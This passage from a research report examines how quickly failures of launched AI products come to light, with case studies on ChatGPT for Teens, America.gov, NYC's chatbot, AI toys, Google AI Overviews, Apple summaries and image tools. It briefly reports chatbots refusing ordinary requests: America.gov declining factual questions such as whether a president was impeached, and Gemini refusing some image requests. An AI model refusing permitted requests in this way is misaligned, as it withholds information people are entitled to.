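The institute inferred from this pattern that alerts depend on weeks of troubling conversations instead of the severity of any one message. OpenAI told the institute that a parent and teenager must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it argued that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. That weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove the institute's, since the accounts with long histories had also been linked the longest. Under either explanation, a child in crisis on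 the first evening would not have triggered an alert, which may matter more to a family than which explanation is right.

OpenAI's objection doesn't seem to affect the hotline and homework results, which don't depend on a parent being notified. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from AI companies, including OpenAI, as ABC News and the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* both disclose in general or specific terms. Any bias from that funding would probably have made the assessment more favorable to OpenAI.

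The figures from before the launch show that most of what the press reported in August and October as the failure of a new product had started earlier, although some measures did get worse. In July, ChatGPT was already doing about four in five homework assignments and leaving out a hotline in two thirds of the responses where the psychiatrists wanted some crisis resource. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who leads AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said the new version wasn't behaving very differently from the old one.

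The launch on 18 August changed the standard by which the chatbot was judged. Writing a 15-year-old's essay had been normal chatbot behaviour, but after the launch it broke a promise, and a journalist could demonstrate this in an afternoon. When a company announces a safety feature, behaviour that nobody would previously have written up becomes a documented failure on launch day. This effect is different from extra attention, although the two look alike in an incident record.

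Outside testers also could not have settled the matter sooner. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the institute had not had a chance to test the new mode when OpenAI announced it. The institute published its assessment on 7 October, 50 days after the launch. The same fault can therefore show up in a journalist's single test in a product's first week and in a systematic test in its eighth.

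### America.gov and the question of which event was the failure

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from official government sources. It was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). Reporters immediately asked it about subjects on which Trump often makes false claims. It answered that federal sources did not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 election, that recent warming comes largely from human emissions, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

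The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. Asked again about 2020, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about whether Trump had been impeached. Legum tracked its answers about grocery prices through the day. In the morning it cited official statistics showing that prices had not fallen sharply, in the afternoon it refused to answer, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) found that on 30 September the chatbot still declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

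Nobody has established why the answers changed, and according to the same article, it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one changed answer would be weak evidence of a deliberate change. But this chatbot gave clear answers in the morning, then within hours refused questions on several subjects in similar words, and some of those refusals later disappeared. That looks much more like someone adjusting a filter than like chance. When CNN's Daniel Dale asked the White House about the answers on launch day, it responded that the chatbot would be updated, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). This is consistent with a deliberate change but doesn't confirm one.

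Someone entering this case in a database could classify the original answers as the failure, because they embarrassed the people who ran the site, and the refusals as the mitigation. The case would then look like an exceptionally fast repair, made within hours of launch. Alternatively, they could treat the original answers as the product working as advertised and the refusals as the failure. The mitigation, if there was one, would then be the partial return of answers that evening.

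The second description is better. The site's stated purpose was to give people information from official sources, and it did. Calling an accurate answer a failure because the operator disliked it would make the operator's wishes the test of whether an AI system works. But refusing to say whether a president was impeached withholds information that the site had offered. The refusals are still a weak candidate for the AI Incident Database, because a person who got no answer could easily look it up elsewhere and nobody has documented any harm. They would fit better in the AIAAIC repository, which also takes controversies.

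Researchers who measure how quickly companies respond tend to treat a change made soon after bad publicity as a repair. In this case, they would count the loss of correct answers as a good result.

### New York's chatbot and talking toys

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's technology and the city's web pages. On 29 March 2024, more than five months later, Colin Lecher of The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that it was giving illegal advice. It told landlords that they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers and shopkeepers that they could refuse cash, both of which city law forbids. It also told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which labour law protects.

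The city strengthened its warnings and kept the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot and said the city would fix its faults while people used it. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he planned to shut it down.

The errors probably took so long to surface largely because they looked like sound advice. An owner who asks whether a shop can go cashless and gets a well-written yes has no reason to take a screenshot. People who already knew the law were best placed to notice the errors, but they had little need for the chatbot. The workers and tenants who stood to lose money were not part of the conversation. The chatbot probably gave bad advice from its first week, since the laws were already in force, but nobody published a test from that week.

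In both 2025 and 2026, the consumer group PIRG found AI toys for children that would discuss sex and explain how to find knives or light matches. PIRG surveys the American toy market every year and first included AI toys in 2025, as Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. NBC News separately got a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. On 23 November 2026, a coalition of more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. By 2 December, Amazon had removed dozens of them.

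Amazon's action was less clear-cut than a ban. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes the removal as applying to brands without Amazon's approval. Amazon said that brands must get approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, counted products from eight brands among those removed but found that a few toys had not been removed. Taking a toy off a website is a weaker step than switching off a chatbot, because other shops could still sell the toy, and those already in homes kept working unless their makers intervened. California is going further with a state law that will soon ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

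News coverage of the removals focuses on the toys' answers and gives little information about when each toy went on sale. A toy that PIRG tested in November 2026 might have been on the market for two years or two weeks. PIRG publishes its findings in November, however old the products are, because people buy toys before Christmas. Dating these failures by their first report would therefore produce a seasonal pattern that reflects PIRG's publication schedule.

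Some failures do begin late, because a chatbot's information can go out of date. If a state moves its voter registration deadline, a chatbot that learned the old date will give the wrong answer unless it looks up the current rule. Its failure rate on such questions will therefore rise after launch, unlike the bathtub curve, which starts with a fall. More people also ask about voting just before an election, so the number of people misled could peak long after launch.

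### What it took to notice

Tay's failure was obvious even to non-experts. Hostile users provoked it deliberately, in public, and wanted others to see it. Bing Chat's failure was nearly as obvious, and ordinary users shared it because it was funny or alarming. In both cases, a reader could tell from a screenshot that something had gone wrong, without checking any facts.

Readers could not recognize the errors in New York's chatbot from a screenshot unless they knew the city's rules on vouchers or cash, and it took a journalist who checked the answers against the law to find them. Galactica's errors were also hard to spot without background knowledge, but they surfaced within about a day because the people trying it out were scientists, and many of them asked about their own field. If Meta had offered the same model to schoolchildren, its invented references might have gone unnoticed for much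 longer.

Some failures stay hidden because the users are unlikely to complain. A small child has no way to report a toy and may not find its conversation strange. A teenager is unlikely to tell their parents that a chatbot should have sent them an alert. To find the failures in both products, someone had to pose as a child. That takes planning and money, so the failures came to light when an organisation had scheduled a test.

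These differences suggest that how soon a failure surfaces has little to do with the product's age. Shocking failures surface early because anyone can recognise them, while plausible ones surface when somebody with the right knowledge checks, which may be on the first day, as with Galactica, or after five months, as in New York. Seven cases can't establish this as a general rule, and the way they were selected probably makes the contrast look neater than it is. Even so, a late report is poor evidence that the failure began late.

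A researcher building a dataset could record the time of first failure as a range instead of a date. New York's chatbot first gave illegal advice between its launch and Lecher's tests, so its age at first failure was between zero and a little over five months. Anyone could have collected answers that might have narrowed this range by asking the chatbot a few dozen questions in October 2023 and saving the replies.

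## Search and news summaries

Errors in a summary should be easier to catch than errors in a chatbot's advice, because readers can compare the summary with the original text. Google's AI Overviews answer searches above the usual links, Apple's notification summaries condense several phone alerts into one, and The Washington Post's AI podcasts turn the paper's articles into a spoken briefing. Users or staff found embarrassing errors in all three within a month of launch.

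| Product | Launch | First public report | First mitigation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | Late May 2024 | By the end of May 2024 | None |
| Notification summaries | 28 October 2024 (US), December 2024 (UK) | 21 November 2024 | Promised in January 2025 | January 2025, for news and entertainment apps |
| Post podcasts | 10 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | None reported | None reported in December 2025 |

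### How a search summary goes wrong

Google's overviews combine a language model with its search engine, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, explain. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Software decides whether a search should get an overview at all.
2. The search engine retrieves pages that seem relevant.
3. The system selects passages that bear on the question.
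4. A version of Google's Gemini model writes a short answer and links to sources.

Retrieval fails when the web has few good pages on a question, a gap Google calls a data void. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject. Google's AI Overview repeated the joke as advice and linked to the company's site.

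A search summary can draw on a bad source even when good pages exist. Forums are often useful because people describe what has worked for them, but a joke on a forum can look just like a tip. One AI overview repeated such a joke as advice, recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

In the last step, the model can misread an accurate source. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that said the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The model can also add something that none of its sources contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes an overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head. It included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

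Google defends the design by saying that overviews show only information backed by top search results, so they generally don't make things up. The rock and glue answers fit this account, since both came from real pages. But Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between an overview's medical accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may be answering largely from its training, or adding links after it has produced an answer. If so, better source pages would fix fewer errors than the four steps suggest.

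### The launch of AI Overviews

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, announced the launch in a blog post on 14 May 2024, which Metro Silicon Valley's *Pizza Glue and Rock Eaters* quotes. The feature went to everyone in the United States. Google had already offered it for about a year to people who signed up for an experiment, originally called Search Generative Experience, and said they had used it billions of times.

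Before the end of the month, people were sharing bad answers on social media. The overview that recommended eating at least one small rock a day went viral after a user posted it on Threads, according to TechRadar. Some other screenshots were fake. Google said that supposed overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Because fakes show failures that never happened, a researcher who collects launch-week screenshots without checking them could overcount failures as well as undercount them.

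*AI Overviews*, a blog post Google published at the end of May, gives the company's explanation. Before launch, Google had asked people to try to provoke bad answers, evaluated samples of typical searches and tested the feature on a share of real search traffic. It had found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that show a passage from a web page. After launch, people made many new kinds of searches, such as how many rocks to eat, which practically nobody had asked Google before the screenshots spread. Some of the new searches were apparently designed to produce errors.

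Google kept the feature running and mitigated the failures with more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited satirical content, and relied less on user-written content where that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some searches where they had not been helpful, and tightened the rules for health searches.

Several of these changes meant that fewer searches triggered an overview, so failures would fall even if the remaining overviews were no better. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026, and on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions. Those figures don't show how far the 2024 restrictions reduced the number of overviews, because Google had by then expanded the feature from seven countries to 229 and changed the model.

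Google also reported policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so most factual mistakes would not count. It also counts each unique query once, however many people ask it.

### Why a year of trials was not enough

The trial was large enough for rare failures to occur. If people used the feature 2 billion times, a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses would have happened about 20 times. Google's point that nothing compares with millions of people using a feature is therefore only a partial explanation.

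A more likely problem is that trial users asked different questions. People who sign up for a search experiment probably use it mostly for ordinary searches. After the first screenshots spread, many people went looking for absurd answers, so each published failure probably led to more of the searches most likely to fail. The failure rate per search could have risen that week even if the software hadn't changed.

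Failures during the trial would also have helped only if someone had noticed and reported them. Google could not read billions of answers, and a sample of typical searches leaves out most of the strange ones. Volunteers may have been more forgiving because they had agreed to try something unfinished. The same answer was more newsworthy once it appeared at the top of an ordinary Google search, to people who had not signed up to test it.

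Much of the trial also tested an earlier system than the one Google launched. In the launch announcement, Reid credited a custom Gemini model, but Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, more than six months after the trial began.

None of this shows that the trial was useless. It may have prevented many worse failures, and those would have left no public trace.

### Did the failure rate fall, or only the attention?

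In January 2026, nearly 20 months after the launch, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an overview had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called the advice "really dangerous". Other overviews gave false information about liver function tests. Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reported that Google removed some health summaries within about ten days.

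Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports that Google disputed the findings and said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". That is a fair concern, since a missing sentence can change medical advice. But Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that when a cancer charity repeated exactly the same search, it got different summaries drawn from different sources. A user could therefore receive bad advice that a reporter or Google could not reproduce an hour later.

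Google again defended the feature by comparing its accuracy with that of featured snippets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison less reassuring. The study covered 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy and found that the two features were inconsistent in 33% of cases where both appeared on the same page. If all of these were true contradictions, at least one answer was wrong each time, and if the features were also equally accurate, each was wrong at least one time in six. Some inconsistencies were probably milder, so the real figure could be lower.

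The best evidence of improvement comes from a test that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Errors fell by about 40%, far more than chance would explain with so many questions.

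However, The Decoder also reports that the share of correct answers that users could not verify through the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google said the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA's questions have clear answers, so the test also provides little evidence about satire or data voids, which caused the problems at launch.

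Two larger audits from 2026 give very different impressions. Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. That is about one contradiction for every three overviews, though some overviews had several. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers could not check social media sources and often collected weather pages after they had changed. If every questionable claim in overviews that cited social media were correct, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

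In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing information. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named one or more specific false or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained at least one. On questions about emergencies, 94.9% of overviews directed the user to medical care with suitable urgency.

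The 22.2% comes to about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. It is not an error rate for all health searches, because physicians presumably wrote such warnings where a mistake was easy to make. The questions were also much longer than ordinary searches, since OpenAI had designed them for chatbots. Overviews still appeared for 96.4% of them, so the 2024 health restrictions evidently did not stop the feature from answering difficult medical questions.

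The two audits differ most in how often they found that sources supported the claims. In health, Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. The first audit had only 74 health overviews, mostly from simpler searches, and the two teams used different software to judge support, so these figures do not establish a decline between April and September.

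Google's AI Overviews became more accurate on one kind of question after a model update, well over a year after launch. Whether the failure rate fell in the weeks after May 2024 is unknown, because nobody published a comparable test from that time. The total number of wrong answers may have risen even as accuracy improved, because Google had extended overviews to more than 2 billion users by July 2025.

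Failures in Google's AI overviews still drew attention in 2026. In June, a German court held Google liable for false overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). In September, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presented new research on another kind of failure. At launch, ordinary users had found the failures and shared them as jokes. Later failures came to light mainly through reporters, researchers and courts, much as a reporter had uncovered the bad legal advice from New York City's chatbot. A record based only on viral screenshots would wrongly suggest that the problem ended in the summer of 2024.

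### Apple's notification summaries

Apple (2024) launched notification summaries on 28 October 2024 for devices set to American English, and promised British English for December. The feature is simpler than a search overview because it doesn't retrieve anything. A small language model on the phone only shortens alerts that have already arrived. But the model has very little text to work with, and news headlines are already so short that dropping one word can reverse the meaning.

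On 21 November, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister. A ProPublica journalist pointed out the error on the social network Bluesky. The error had little apparent effect, and the Times declined to comment to the BBC.

The feature reached Britain in the second week of December. Within days, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the American executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC announced on 13 December that it had complained to Apple, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024). The error was much like the one in November, but this time a large news organisation objected to having its name attached to a false story and could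 publicise its objection.

Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics considered a label inadequate. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other false alerts under the BBC's name included one that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet begun, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple then switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, first in a test version of its software and on 27 January for all users. Apple called the suspension temporary, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

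The delay before the suspension depends on which dates a researcher uses. The suspension reached all users 45 days after the BBC's complaint, but 67 days after the Netanyahu error. Whether an error counts as early also depends on the launch date used. The Mangione error came in the first week of the British launch, but more than six weeks after Apple released the feature in the United States. Counting each country's release as a new launch would make one fault look like two early failures.

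Apple had tested the feature before release. In its account of the underlying models, Apple (2024) describes grading 750 summaries for each intended use, including notifications. Graders scored each summary on five dimensions and marked it "poor" if it failed on any of them. Apple acknowledged that summaries sometimes dropped important nuance. Turning an arrest warrant into an arrest is an error of this kind.

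But 750 examples are too few to rule out rare errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that one news summary in 1,000 contains a serious falsehood and that a million phones each produce ten news summaries a day. A sample of 750 would have a 47% chance of including no serious falsehoods, but the phones would produce about 10,000 false summaries a day. Grading summaries for general quality also gives little indication of how much damage one false headline can do under a newspaper's name.

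Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could now choose which categories of app to include, and that Apple put the summaries in italics with a label naming its AI. Only the news and entertainment category had a warning. According to AppleInsider, Apple used red text to tell users that summaries might change the meaning of headlines and that they should verify the information. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the finished iOS 26 also included the summaries.

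Apple said it had improved the summaries, and it may well have done so. Users who follow the warning still have to open the articles that the feature was supposed to save them from opening. A later false headline would also look like less of an embarrassing surprise than it did in 2024, because iOS 26 users have accepted that risk by ticking a box.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post introduced Your Personal Podcast in its mobile app on Wednesday, 10 December 2025. Listeners could choose topics, a length and AI hosts, and the software wrote and read out a briefing based on the newspaper's journalism. Staff began reporting problems the same day, according to Status. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) made the problems public on Thursday, less than 48 hours after release. Four people described errors ranging from mispronunciations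 to invented or misattributed quotes. Some episodes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position.

The errors surfaced quickly because the Post's own journalists were listening, and a reporter recognises an invented quote in their own article at once.

Three days later, Tani (2025) published figures from the company's internal review in *‘Iterate through’*. In three rounds of tests, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet the paper's standards. The reviewers doubted that further small changes to the model's instructions would help much. The product review team still recommended release, with a label warning of possible errors and a plan to keep working on the problems.

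The Post told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, because it wanted as complete a list of problems as possible. A failed script might have contained a fabricated quote or something much smaller, so the failure figures do not mean that two thirds of episodes were false. Still, if the released podcasts were no better than the scripts in the best round, someone who listened on five days would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of hearing five episodes that met the testers' standard.

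A Post spokesperson told Semafor, which published both of Tani's reports, that the podcast was still in beta and that the company launches products only after they prove successful with customers. The Post had nevertheless announced the podcast and offered it to its intended audience, the users of its app. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the company kept to its plan. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025).

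### What the companies knew

Google knew before launch that overviews sometimes made mistakes, because it had compared their accuracy with that of featured snippets. It considered the result good enough, but it probably did not know about the rock and glue answers. It accepted an average error rate without knowing what the worst answers would look like or how entertaining people would find them.

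It is less clear what Apple knew before its October release. It knew that summaries could lose important details, but its published tests don't show whether anyone had seen a false news headline. By mid-December, Apple knew of the failure from the BBC's complaint but left the feature running for another month.

The Post had the clearest warning. It released the podcasts even though its tests had found a high failure rate and its reviewers expected further small changes to help little. A larger test or a longer trial might have caught some of Google's and Apple's errors, but the Post already had its test results and would have needed a rule that stopped the release when most scripts failed.

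## Recommendation, feed and image features

Users can check a news summary against its source article, but they have no similar way to check whether a video was recommended correctly. Instagram picks each video from a huge supply, based largely on what the user has watched, liked and skipped. Feeds therefore differ from user to user, and users don't know what the correct feed would have been.

### Why recommendation failures leave so little trace

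When a chatbot gives a shocking answer, a journalist can often get a similar one by typing the same question. A recommendation can't be checked this way because its input is the account's whole history. A screenshot can prove that a violent video appeared, but not that the system had a fault. The user may have lingered on a similar clip the day before, or the software may have misjudged one video out of thousands.

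Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed normally includes one violent video in every 500, and a fault triples that rate. Someone who watches 100 videos a day has an 18% chance of seeing at least one on a normal day, and a 45% chance during the fault. Most users would still see none on any given day, and those who saw one would have little reason to think it unusual. The company could see the change at once, because the daily total would jump from 200,000 violent videos to 600,000 across a million such users.

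A fault is easier to notice when it changes many feeds in the same way. *Social Media Platform Apologizes to 1990s Rock Band* (Catlin, 2026) describes Instagram's apology in October 2026 for recommending the band Creed far more than it had meant to. The fault did little harm, but users could compare what they were seeing.

More serious harm can build up too slowly for any one recommendation to look like the cause. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in November 2017. According to evidence at her inquest, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100, or nearly twelve a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022, almost five years after her death, the coroner concluded that online material, some of which she had not asked for, had contributed to it. No day in those six months is the obvious date of a failure.

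Outsiders usually have to create a feed in order to study it. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test by the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism. Its staff opened new Instagram accounts and watched antisemitic videos, and in less than an hour they found little else in the feed. This is good evidence of how far Instagram's recommendations will follow an apparent interest, but it doesn't show how many real users end up with such a feed or when the problem began. The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision to moderate less from January 2025, but testing that claim would require results from similar accounts in 2024.

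Repairs can be just as hard to date. On 17 November 2026, Meta said it had adjusted Instagram's recommendations in India to reduce sexually suggestive and violent material from accounts that users don't follow, according to The New Indian Express' *Instagram fine-tunes recommendation systems in India to curb sexually suggestive, violent content* (2026). Meta was presumably responding to a problem, but the problem has no obvious start date.

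### Three failures with dates

The failures that do reach the record tend to be sudden, and visible to many people at once.

| Failure | Change that preceded it | First public report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Trending list | Automation on 26 August 2016 | 28 August 2016 | Story removed 29 August, new selection method in January 2017 |
| Microsoft's travel guide | Staff cuts in 2020, link doubtful | Mid-August 2023 | Article removed within about a day |
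| Violent videos in Instagram Reels | Never disclosed | 26 February 2025 | By 27 February 2025 |

Facebook introduced Trending, a list of popular news topics, in 2014. Software collected candidate topics, and contractors chose among them and wrote short descriptions. In May 2016, the press accused the team of political bias. Facebook said it had found no systematic bias, but decided to automate more of the work sooner than planned. On Friday 26 August it dismissed 26 contractors, according to Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm*. By Sunday, Facebook was promoting a false story in the list that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The story stayed up until early Monday.

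Quartz understood that only engineers would still work on Trending, but Facebook's *Search FYI*, which announced the change, promised that people would still confirm that each topic was tied to a current news event. A hoax can pass that check, because a false story with more than 200,000 likes looks a lot like a current event. *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Facebook apologised and said the story had met the criteria for trending but should have been flagged as fake.

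The dismissals came two days before the hoax, but an earlier change probably mattered too. In May 2016, three months before the dismissals, Facebook had announced that it would drop another safeguard, its list of trusted news outlets. According to IFLScience, neither of the sites behind the Kelly story would have been on that list.

More false stories trended on Facebook after the Kelly story. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* covers every story that trended on four accounts during workdays from 31 August to 22 September. Five were fake and three were badly inaccurate, which is about one every two workdays. The true number may have been higher, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, because Facebook personalised the list and the Post checked it only during working hours. Nobody had run the same audit before 26 August, so it's unclear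 how much worse the list had become.

Facebook removed the Kelly story within about a day but took five months to change how it chose topics. Until then, a single very popular post could make a topic trend. From January 2017, the software counted how many publishers were covering a topic, according to *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (Cathcart, 2017). Facebook also stopped personalising the list, so everyone in a region saw the same topics. Facebook said it did this to help people find important news they might otherwise miss. The change also made the list easier to audit, since one account was enough to see what a whole region saw.

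Facebook permanently removed Trending in June 2018, 22 months after the hoax. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) attributes the decision to the feature's small share of clicks to news publishers (less than 1.5%) and to users finding it less and less useful. Someone compiling a dataset carelessly might record the removal as a response to the hoax.

In August 2023, a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa listed the city's food bank as an attraction and suggested visiting on an empty stomach. Every reader saw the same published article, so one screenshot was enough to prove the error. Microsoft removed the guide within about a day of it being mocked online. Some critics connected the error with Microsoft's 2020 decision to drop dozens of journalists from its MSN news service and rely more on automation, though the three-year gap weakens the case for that connection. Microsoft blamed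 human error and said it had produced the text using algorithmic techniques and human review, not a large language model.

The violent videos in Instagram Reels are the purest recommendation failure of the three. On 26 February 2025, users in several countries complained that their feeds had filled with videos of killings and gruesome injuries, including some users who had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content. By the next day Meta had apologised and said it had fixed an error, but it did not explain what had changed. Many users suspected that the cut in moderation a month earlier was responsible, but Meta denied any connection. The denial is plausible, since looser rules would probably let in violent material gradually, and this surge lasted only about a day.

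Trending was already more than two years old, and Reels more than four. Facebook's trouble with Trending followed an update, and Instagram's with Reels probably did too, because a recommendation system that has worked for years seldom changes suddenly on its own.

### Malfunctions and rejected designs

Image features leave better evidence because each complaint usually comes with a picture. The picture may show a malfunction, where the system did something its makers had not intended, or a system that worked as designed but whose design people rejected, often because it used someone's face or words without meaningful consent. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether people would still have objected if the system had worked perfectly.

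| Feature | Launch | First public report | First mitigation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people | 1 February 2024 | About 20 February 2024 | None before withdrawal | 22 February to late August 2024 |
| Meta AI app's public feed | 29 April 2025 | By mid-June 2025 | Mid-June 2025, clearer warning | None in response |
| Grok's image editing on X | Late December 2025 | Within days | 9 January 2026, paying users only | None |
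| Meta's Instagram photo tool | 7 July 2026 | By 9 July 2026 | None | 10 July 2026 |
| Google Earth's image tool | 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | None | 31 July 2026 |

Gemini is the clearest malfunction. Image models often draw mostly white people when a request doesn't specify who should appear, so Google had tuned its chatbot to show a wider range of people. Gemini did this even when it didn't fit the request, and produced Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. Google hadn't wanted such pictures either, and historically accurate ones would have prevented most of the criticism. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating any pictures of people about two days after the complaints spread. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks. It began to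 return six months later, at first only for paying customers.

Muse Image, an image generator in the Meta AI chatbot, had a tool that let anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account generate pictures of its owner from the photos there. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reports that Meta switched the feature on by default and that the owner received no notification. The complaint was about consent, so better pictures would have made it stronger.

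Fortune (2026) was already reporting outrage among Instagram users on 9 July. The same day, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out and said only a clear opt-in would be acceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The law firm CMS noted in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the underlying technology was not particularly new. People had been able to make fake pictures of strangers for years, but Meta had now offered them other users' photos to make images from.

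Press accounts differ on how long the tool lasted. Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, put it at three days, but three weeks later wrote that it had lasted a week. Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* gives "within four days", and Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* gives less than a week. According to the time stamps on *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta published the announcement at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added the notice of removal at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, three days and nearly five hours later. This is consistent with "within four days" but not with "a week".

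Some headlines also exaggerated what Meta withdrew. It removed only the option to draw on other people's accounts, and Muse Image stayed available. It is less clear whether Meta meant the removal to be permanent. Lacsina reports that Meta told TechCrunch it had paused the feature and might bring it back, but in its own announcement Meta said only that the option is no longer available.

The public feed in the Meta AI app had raised a similar problem a year earlier. It displayed chatbot conversations that users had posted, and by mid-June 2025 journalists had found questions there about illnesses, legal trouble and other private matters, some posted under real names. Meta correctly said that nothing became public unless the user chose to share it, but many of these people evidently didn't realise they were publishing to strangers. The feed worked as designed, and Meta responded by making the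 warning before posting more explicit.

When people object to a feature's design, complaints tend to come soon after launch because they don't depend on a rare event. Even the first picture of an unwilling stranger is objectionable, and people can complain as soon as they learn what the feature does. Such complaints do cluster after launch, but this clustering isn't evidence that products become safer per use as they age.

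### Grok and Google Earth

The worst of these cases was partly a malfunction and partly a rejected design. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a button that let users edit posted pictures with the chatbot Grok. Users soon had Grok redraw real women in bikinis or transparent clothes and post the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals are approximate, but the number of images would be very large even if the estimate were far too high.

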